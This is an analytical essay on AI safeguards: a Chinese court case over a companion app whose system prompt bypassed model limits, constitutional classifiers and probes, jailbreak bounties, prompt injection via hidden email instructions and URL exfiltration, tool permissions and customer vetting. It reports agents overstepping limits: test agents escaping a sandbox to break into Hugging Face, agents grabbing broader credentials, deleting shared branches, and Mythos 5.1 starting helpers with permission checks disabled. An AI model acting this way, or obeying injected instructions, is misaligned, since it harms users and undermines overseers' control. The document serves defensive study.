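The system prompt of AlienChat, a companion app that ran on a foreign model, became evidence in a criminal trial. According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the lead developer's prompt told the model that "explicit sexual content" was to be expected. The app launched in June 2023 and had 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of them paying, when police detained the developers in April 2024.

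The trial court found that the developers had edited the prompts to get past the model's ethical limits. The defence lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that the developer had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and meet users' emotional needs. Zhou also said technical experts had backed the claim that the model was prone to explicit content anyway.

This finding affected which offence the developers were convicted of, as well as the verdict. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* explains that prosecutors had charged them with disseminating obscene material, but the court convicted them of producing it. According to 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, the edits to the prompt were a main reason for the change. An app that only passed on the model's output would fit "disseminating" better.

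A Shanghai appeal court ended the case on 3 December 2026. It changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" and left the sentences at four years and 18 months, the defence lawyer told the newspaper 扬子晚报 (*“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*, 2026). The first reports of the ruling did not give the court's reasons, but the court kept "producing" in the conviction, which suggests that it accepted the trial court's view of the prompt.

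Examiners judged 3,618 of 12,495 sampled chats (29%) obscene, and these involved 141 of the 150 paying users in the sample. The problem was widespread, but these figures don't establish how much of the content the prompt caused. Users also steered the conversations, and the model may have produced obscene content readily. Running the same messages with and without the disputed prompt would help to separate these causes. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned the whole legal approach, arguing that the developers had at most helped users who were not themselves charged.

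A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, reached a similar conclusion about an image service that had generated more than 370,000 pictures. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that a generative model with built-in safety filters is not in itself a criminal tool. The six defendants had turned it into one by rewriting system prompts and using other technical means to bypass the filters. The court held that the defendants had substantial control over the output, because users could choose characters and type requests only within a framework the defendants had built, and none of the six appealed.

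### What a test of the model can miss

Courts can examine a system prompt after harm has occurred, but a test before release has to anticipate the prompt, which may change the next day. Grok 4.20's audit results are the clearest evidence of this problem, because its rate of cooperation with misuse rose from 18% to 32% with no change to the weights. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who saw only the 18% figure would have a poor idea of what the model might do in someone else's product.

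Some proposals for regulating modified models would not account for this. Sun and colleagues describe one by Hacker and Holweg that classes system prompts as insubstantial modifications and jailbreaking as a substantial one. In AlienChat, the system prompt was itself the jailbreak, according to the trial court, so a rule based on technique would put the same edit in both classes. It would make more sense to classify an edit by how much it changes the system's behaviour.

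Testing the model is still worthwhile. Good refusal training limits what a prompt can do, as Grok 4.20's chat results suggest, and testers can find those limits by including hostile prompts. To test a particular product, they need to use the prompt it will run with and repeat at least the main tests when that prompt changes. This takes far less work than retraining, and a trivial edit such as a typo correction doesn't require rerunning every test.

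Publishing the prompt would let outsiders notice some changes. But xAI had already published prompts for Grok before the July incident, and they didn't include the lines it later blamed. This is a problem for anyone who relies on disclosure, including US government buyers who request vendors' system prompts. A buyer would need some way to check that the prompt it received is the one the model is running on.

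## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier, unlike a system prompt, can stop an answer partway through, because separate software acts on the classifier's score. Anthropic and OpenAI use classifiers mainly against biological, chemical and cyber misuse, where one successful jailbreak could do the most damage.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic has described its method in unusual detail in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with plain-language rules, called a constitution, on what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons block help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The list of allowed subjects is essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples would probably block anything that resembled chemistry.

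The researchers then generate training examples by having a language model without refusal training write requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and rephrase this material or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add harmless questions from contractors and train a language model to tell harmful text from harmless.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the request before the model answered. The other scored the answer at every token, estimating from the text so far how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the score passed a threshold, the software cut the answer off. It couldn't reverse that decision, so by the last quarter of training the researchers scored each point in an answer by the highest probability reached up to then:

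p_t = max σ(z_s) over all s ≤ t,

where z_s is the classifier's raw score at token s and σ converts it to a probability. A single false alarm early in a long harmless answer therefore counts as an error for everything after it, as it would for the user whose answer stopped.

The developer chooses what happens after a classifier flags an exchange. The 2025 system blocked the exchange, while Fable 5 sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5.

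### What the first tests found

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works across nearly all the questions in a subject. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

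After an estimated 4,700 hours of attempts, nobody had found a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions. Many of the better attempts exploited the grading, for example by producing answers so long that they gained points through length. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed subjects. The classifiers cut the success rate of thousands of machine-written jailbreaks from 86%, with refusal training alone, to under 5%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error for a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model took 23.7% more computation.

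Anthropic opened a version of this system to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether their answers were good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have responded to the attacks.

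### Reading the model's internal states

An answer can look harmless when it is read without the request. Testers exploited this in the 2025 design, which scored requests and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the request. This caught more attacks but took 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less.

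They settled on a probe. As a model processes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers that it normally discards. A probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b),

where h_t stands for the internal numbers at token t, and w and b come from training on labelled conversations. In training, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. In an example based on a mid-sized open model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

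In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system blends the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The blend works better than either score alone, probably because a probe and a classifier share fewer errors than two classifiers would. On attack data, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. As with the rule list and AI judges that Yang compared, combining different mechanisms adds more protection than combining similar ones.

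Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
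| One classifier reading both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the firmest result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which makes it practical to screen all traffic.

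The evidence on security is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but I calculate that they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The differences between the three newer designs could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% with the new system. The fall is just under a third when the new system is compared with the older design as rebuilt for the 2026 tests, and both intermediate designs refused fewer harmless queries than the final one. The 0.05% is an average over all users, few of whom ask about pathogens. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a working biologist would presumably see a refusal rate well above 0.05%.

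### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI describes a similar design for its GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a larger model trained to reason about the safety policy assigns the answer to a risk category and blocks high-risk answers. On the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, probes also monitor the model's internal states. When a probe flags a possible problem, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

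OpenAI tested this system on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. It caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. In biology, the check on prompts caught 87.7% and the check on the model's answers caught 89.7%. If their misses were independent, only about 1.3% of harmful cases would get past both checks, but 5.2% did. In cybersecurity, the answer check alone caught 79.8%, so the prompt check added less than one percentage point. These comparisons assume that OpenAI measured all the rates on the same cases, which it doesn't state. If it did, the prompt check missed nearly all the cybersecurity cases that the answer check missed.

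Outside results seem much worse, but they may well measure the model alone and not the monitor. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, found that the largest GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. According to OpenAI's account of SecureBio's assessment, the system-level biology filters were off.

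With safeguards on, the later GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should refuse, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It answered 95.3% of the harmless prompts, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra blocked more harmful prompts than Sol but also refused nearly five times as many harmless ones.

### Missed harm and blocked work

A developer chooses how high a classifier's score must be before the system blocks a request. The inequality for refusals, pH > (1 − p)B, also gives a rule for this threshold. With p as the probability that a particular request is harmful, blocking is worthwhile when

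p > B / (B + H).

If blocking a harmful request prevents 1,000 times as much harm as blocking an honest one causes, the system should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and nearly everything it blocks near that threshold will be innocent. Sending the request to a weaker model instead of blocking it reduces the honest user's loss to the difference between the two models' answers. It also prevents less harm if the weaker model can help an attacker, so it makes sense only when that model is much less dangerous.

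Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless and calls this a "safety margin". In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, it sorts requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories, and they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

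Penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission, counts as high-risk dual use. A request for help with an attack can look the same with or without that permission, so a classifier cannot reliably tell the two apart from the text alone, however it is tuned.

Anthropic went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It judged that the model could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. The block let people use the model for other work sooner, but it also sent students and doctors with biology questions to a weaker model.

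Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier on 7 August 2026, and in the company's own testing the update cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 can now help interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms. It still diverts requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says professional biologists can't yet use it for research.

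A developer can get a reduction like that by raising the classifier's threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through, or by improving the classifier, which can avoid missing more harm. Anthropic describes mostly the second kind of change, and says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. However, the announcement doesn't give the rate of missed harmful requests before and after the change, so outsiders such as customers and regulators can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up.

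### How long skilled testers need

AISI attacks AI systems to measure how long a determined attacker would need to get past their safeguards, which catch rates on a fixed set of questions don't show. It found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested for its December 2025 trends report (UKTN, 2025), but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

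Safeguards protect against some kinds of harm better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's red-team lead, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. This gap fits with how classifiers work, since each one covers only the subjects in its rules. The talk credits developers' effort and investment for improved resistance to jailbreaks, and says that more capable models aren't automatically harder to break.

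Cyber misuse seems harder to block than biological misuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI later tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in each, often within hours. OpenAI says these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By contrast, two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues measured cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

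OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

AISI's testers had advantages that criminals lack. They could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and see immediately which classifier had fired. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI models with some guardrails removed and switched off selected protections on request. An outsider would probably need longer than AISI did to find a jailbreak. But once somebody publishes one that works, others can use it within minutes, at least until the developer responds.

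Prize competitions can also make a system look stronger than it is. Anthropic tested a design with a small classifier followed by a larger one in its bounty programme, and no participant found a jailbreak that got it to answer all the questions. Experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

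Testing improves the product. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak, because it decided fixing that one attack wasn't enough. OpenAI's own automated search found a jailbreak that let GPT-5.6 complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, almost the same as the model's normal score. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, which fell to 0% after further fixes. This is good evidence that safeguards outside the model provided most of the protection against this attack, though the 0% applies only to an attack OpenAI already knew about.

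### Where the classifiers don't reach

Classifiers are optional for anyone running an open-weight model. A responsible deployer can add them, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are published for this purpose. Probes transfer less easily because developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version. Further training by a customer also changes the internal states that a probe reads, which may make the probe less accurate without anyone noticing.

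Coverage can vary on hosted services too. The smallest GPT-5.6 model doesn't have the new probes. GPT-6 Astra has an additional monitor that checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor in the Chat Completions API, an interface for other companies' software, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On some requests through the newer Responses API, the monitor can send an alert but can't link the steps of a task together or pause the task automatically.

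When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, according to OpenAI. The biology and cyber misuse monitors, by contrast, apply to all of Astra's conversations. The statement "the model is monitored" could therefore be true of one safeguard but not another on the same connection.

What a user can get from Astra depends on their level of access as well as the connection. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that required writing working exploits for software flaws. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's own refusals, but a test under one form of access would be a very poor guide to results under the other.

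When a customer uses a model through a partner's cloud, the people who act on a classifier's alarm may not work for the model's developer. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, authorised Microsoft employees review flagged content when the classifiers can't settle a case. Here, as with Amazon's hosting of Fable 5, a law that requires the developer to investigate misuse may apply to a company that never sees the conversation.

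Even a good classifier needs software that acts promptly on its flags. During Anthropic's bounty programme for the first prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak because an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through each time the classifier flagged an answer. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same, as Fable 5's biology update showed. OpenAI fixed jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's safeguards during more than a month of outside testing, and it keeps a team to fix jailbreaks after launch. A test report that gives only the model's name can be out of date within weeks, so it should also record the classifier version, the threshold and the type of access the testers used.

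## Limits on what an agent can do with its tools

An AI agent acts by writing tool calls. To send an email, for example, the model outputs the name of a tool, a recipient and a message. The harness, the software around the model, runs or blocks the call and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next call, and so on until the task ends.

A tool permission limits what an agent can do when it calls a tool. Both the harness and the service the agent is calling can enforce it. Unlike a trained refusal or a line in the system prompt, a permission works whatever the model writes.

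Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and commands the user has chosen to allow. In manual mode, the user has to approve most other calls, including file edits. In auto mode, file edits inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later, and a classifier checks most of the rest, such as shell commands and web requests.

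### What software can restrict

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out. If the agent has no payment tool, it has no direct way to pay anyone.

The next limit is a narrow credential. A credential is the password or key that the agent uses with another service, and that service enforces what the key can do. An agent that writes sales reports needs a key that can read the sales table but not delete it. Agents sometimes seek more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and it chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. Another agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other keys, so a narrow credential may not help much if the agent can find a broader one.

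An isolated environment, or sandbox, keeps the agent away from other files, machines and networks. Most useful work needs some connection to the outside, and an agent can escape through that connection. Lu and Bengio describe OpenAI test agents that were supposed to have internet access only for installing software packages. The agents exploited a flaw in the installation service, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. In separate tests of Anthropic's models, a configuration error left machines online even though the agents' instructions described a simulation without internet access.

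A spending cap limits the size of a loss. An agent using a payment card with a $200 limit can't lose $2,000, even if someone persuades it to try. Caps on emails per hour or computing time work the same way. These caps don't block bad actions that stay within the limit, so they are mostly a backstop. Claude Code has a similar limit on blocked actions. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

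### Prompt injection

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrates prompt injection with an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. Browser agents are especially exposed because, according to Anthropic, any web page or advertisement can carry such an instruction.

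Developers train models to ignore these instructions, which seems to work fairly well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's internal test. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported a rate equivalent to 0.21%. The improvement is uneven across the product line. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives an October figure for GPT-6 Sol equivalent to 2.87%, nearly fourteen times Astra's rate.

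Anthropic's September figures for Fable 5.1 vary much more with the test:

| Task | Attacks | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, other tools and computer control | 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked across many models | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 tries | Not reported |
| Coding | Automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 scenarios, 200 tries at each | 56.87% of tries | 12.80% of tries |
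| Computer control | Automated attacker optimised on the same 14 scenarios, 200 tries at each | 0.07% of tries | 0.07% of tries |
| Browsing | Attacks developed against an older Claude model, 110 scenarios, 10 tries at each | 2.64% of tries | 0% |

The safeguards here are probes that scan what the agent reads and, for browsing, a classifier that also checks its actions. The first row comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on the best competing model in Anthropic's comparison succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time. For most of the other competing models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra.

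Anthropic considers the strongest coding attacker unrealistic because a real attacker wouldn't know the exact setup and would risk detection with every attempt. This argument is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a popular product with default settings, because an attacker can get a copy and practise on it.

In the test that produced the 56.87%, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier sent roughly 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. So a classifier meant to prevent misuse by customers made the system easier for outsiders to hijack. Testing either safeguard alone would have missed this.

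These figures describe the September model; Anthropic released the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Comparing developers is even harder. According to VentureBeat, in spring 2026 Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI published them for one, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

Even a very low rate of successful attacks is a problem if the damage is permanent. Willison (2026) discussed a public test of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which some 6,000 attempts to extract a secret all failed. If later attacks resembled those, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.05%. This is three divided by the number of attempts, a standard upper estimate for something that hasn't happened yet. But later attackers may have better ideas, and Willison still advises against any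 deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Two email assistants

Suppose two companies give their staff email assistants built on the same model. The first assistant can read the inbox and send messages. The second can read the inbox and save drafts, but its credential doesn't let it send anything. An attacker sends both companies an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages.

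If the attack works on the first assistant, the messages leave the company within seconds and nobody can get them back. The attacker could also make the assistant write to colleagues in the employee's name and perhaps include the same hidden text, so that their assistants read it too.

The second assistant is just as easy to fool, but the result is a draft addressed to a stranger, which the employee will probably notice and delete. An injection could still change the bank details in a reply about an invoice, which a busy employee might send, or keep an urgent warning out of the morning's summary.

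If q is the chance that an injection works and D is the damage that the agent's permissions allow, the expected damage from one attack is

qD.

Training reduces q, the chance that an attack succeeds, and permissions reduce D, the damage from each success. At GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%, about two attacks in every 1,000 would succeed, and at GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, about 29 would. These rates are averages over many different attacks, so one email sent to 1,000 inboxes might work on nearly all of them or on none. At the first company, each success could expose a month of correspondence. At the second, the damage from automatic sending is zero whatever the value of q, so the company can rule out that damage without knowing how good the model's training is.

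This holds only if the assistant has no other way to get data out. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent with email, database and browsing tools, whose outgoing emails go through a filter. The agent puts confidential data into a web address and opens that address with the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. Giving the draft-only assistant a browser could undo most of its protection in the same way. EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an injection to extract data without the user doing anything, according to Cross.

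McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, concludes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether that program's actions will comply with a given policy. McCann therefore proposes that programs should only be able to request actions, in a fixed format, and that a single gate should check whether each request has the required permission. The gate doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

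The theorem is about all possible programs, so it doesn't rule out a classifier that is right nearly all the time on the programs people actually run. McCann accepts that layers of imperfect checks can be safe enough for many uses. The proposal works much better for narrow tools than for broad ones. A request to save a draft is easy to check, but a Python script may contain almost any action, so the gate again has to judge what a program will do. For this reason, Claude Code's auto mode ignores a user's rule allowing all Python commands.

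Permissions can also block too much, since an assistant that can't send email is less useful. Researchers are looking for designs that keep more of that usefulness. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a defence for groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded against it on one benchmark, and on another its average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. That would be a small loss if the results held up outside the benchmarks.

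### How carefully people approve

The first company could keep the send button and have the assistant ask before sending each message. But people approve nearly every request. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 it reported 97%. High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

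In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

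Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the two checks together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. I expect people to do better than 13.6% when their own company's data is at stake, but perhaps not enough better to be relied on. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect different users or tasks.

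Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were presumably just poor, but people probably also pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a hundred small ones. Asking for approval only before an email goes to a new outside address would probably work better than asking before every action. A company that relies on constant approval prompts to meet the EU AI Act's human-oversight duty for high-risk systems may be getting very little oversight.

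Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its classifier did worse on a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17%.

### An agent that deleted the wrong branches

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent deleted branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository, from a shared server. No attacker was involved. A user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

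The server accepted the command, so the agent's credential must have allowed it, and a permission check would have found nothing wrong. A credential that could delete only branches the agent had created would have prevented the loss without anyone having to interpret the request. The same log records an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

Auto mode should now block a deletion like this, because the request was vague and the action irreversible. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous and then wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. An instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

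### Who sets the limits

A model's developer can choose safe defaults in its own products. Anthropic always runs injection probes in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and users can't switch them off. Claude Code users, however, can switch off permission checks. By June 2026, 62% of them had done so or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

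An employer can override some of these choices. Its administrators can fix the permission mode for the whole organisation, add actions that the classifier must never approve, or turn auto mode off. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, it initially left it optional for large companies and for customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The permission mode also matters when Claude Code runs unattended inside other software. According to Anthropic's documentation, if no mode is set, recent versions deny any tool call that needs approval unless the customer has written a rule or script that allows it.

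Limits on an agent's tools can matter as much as the model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's coding tool Codex had full access, and 5.83% of the time when Codex reviewed actions automatically, with the same model weights. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 720 attempts in auto mode. With permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The attacks came from efforts to attack an older Claude model. OpenAI has since updated its automatic review, so the gap between the companies may have changed.

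A company that builds its own agent on a developer's model usually writes the harness, chooses the tools and issues the credentials. The developer may never learn that the agent can delete a customer database, so buyers can't judge from the developer's published injection rate how much damage a successful attack would do. They would need the deployer's list of tools and credentials. Sometimes even the deployer doesn't control what the agent can do. In the gym-class case, the booking service lacked a check and let the agent cancel a stranger's place.

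An agent shouldn't be able to change its own limits. During internal use, Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with their permission checks disabled, apparently to finish the user's task. A deployer can prevent this by keeping the permission settings where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

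## Controls on accounts and customers

Account controls limit who can use an AI system, whereas tool permissions limit what an agent can reach. Account controls also include what a company does once it learns something about a customer. They can draw on information outside the current request, such as a passport, a payment record or what the same person asked last week.

### Identity, location and age

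Opening an account with an AI assistant usually takes little more than an email address or a phone number. Companies ask for more when the risks are greater. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to verify themselves with a government ID before using its most advanced models through the API, and Anthropic has refused to serve companies whose majority owners are from countries it excludes, such as China.

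An ID check identifies the person who registered an account, but someone else may be using it. Services mostly infer location from the internet address, which a customer can disguise by routing traffic through another country. Location is also a poor guide to nationality, which is the test used in a US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's newest models.

Age is harder to establish, because children can invent a birth date and many have no ID. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as when an account is active. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or an ID. Canada's Bill C-34, which would bar under-16s from some social media services, would probably lead to similar checks. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that platforms would approve most adults based on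 their search and posting history, and require photo ID or a face scan from anyone close to 16.

Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users are underage, and its age estimator catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. With these invented numbers, the service restricts 90 children and 45 adults, so a third of those restricted are adults, and ten children get through. A stricter setting would catch some of those ten but also send more adults to the face scan. Bill C-34 would require age checks to be effective and to protect privacy, and would require companies to destroy the data afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls it an open question whether existing technology can meet all these requirements at once. Some US state laws on companion chatbots also depend on knowing a user's age.

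### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a company checks a customer before lifting particular safeguards for them. The check provides some of the information that a classifier lacks when a penetration tester and a thief send the same request.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. They were already members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government, and Anthropic planned to let other security organisations apply later. It also planned a separate programme to give a small number of life-science researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still on, so approval in one field wouldn't lift the safeguards in the other. The announcement names the kinds of organisation Anthropic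 wanted but doesn't set out a test that applicants must pass. In November, Anthropic still limited the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to approved partners.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which began in February 2026, is open to more people. Individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for a whole team, but only a smaller group gets the most permissive models. In 2025, OpenAI described a biology programme that considers each institution's purpose and its biosafety and security controls. Approved researchers get more detailed answers, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and can act against their accounts.

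The rule for classifier thresholds shows why vetting customers helps. In the earlier example, blocking a request was worthwhile once the chance of harm passed about 0.1%. Suppose 0.2% of all people who ask for a working exploit are criminals, but only 0.002% of the vetted customers who ask are. The system should then block requests from the public and help the vetted customers, even though the requests are identical.

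Vetting also makes some accounts much more valuable to steal. GPT-6 Astra completed most of OpenAI's exploit-writing tasks with vetted access and almost none without it, so a stolen login could be worth more to a criminal than any jailbreak. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen company credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Checks therefore have to continue after a customer is approved. Mythos 5 customers, for example, are subject to the same data retention and automated review as Fable 5 customers.

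Honest users outside the programmes lose a lot. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times as fast, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. At launch, a university laboratory outside the programme couldn't use the model for most such work. But the model was also good at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and that ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A large bank or drug company can probably prove its good faith much more easily than a freelance security tester.

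### What monitoring sees across conversations

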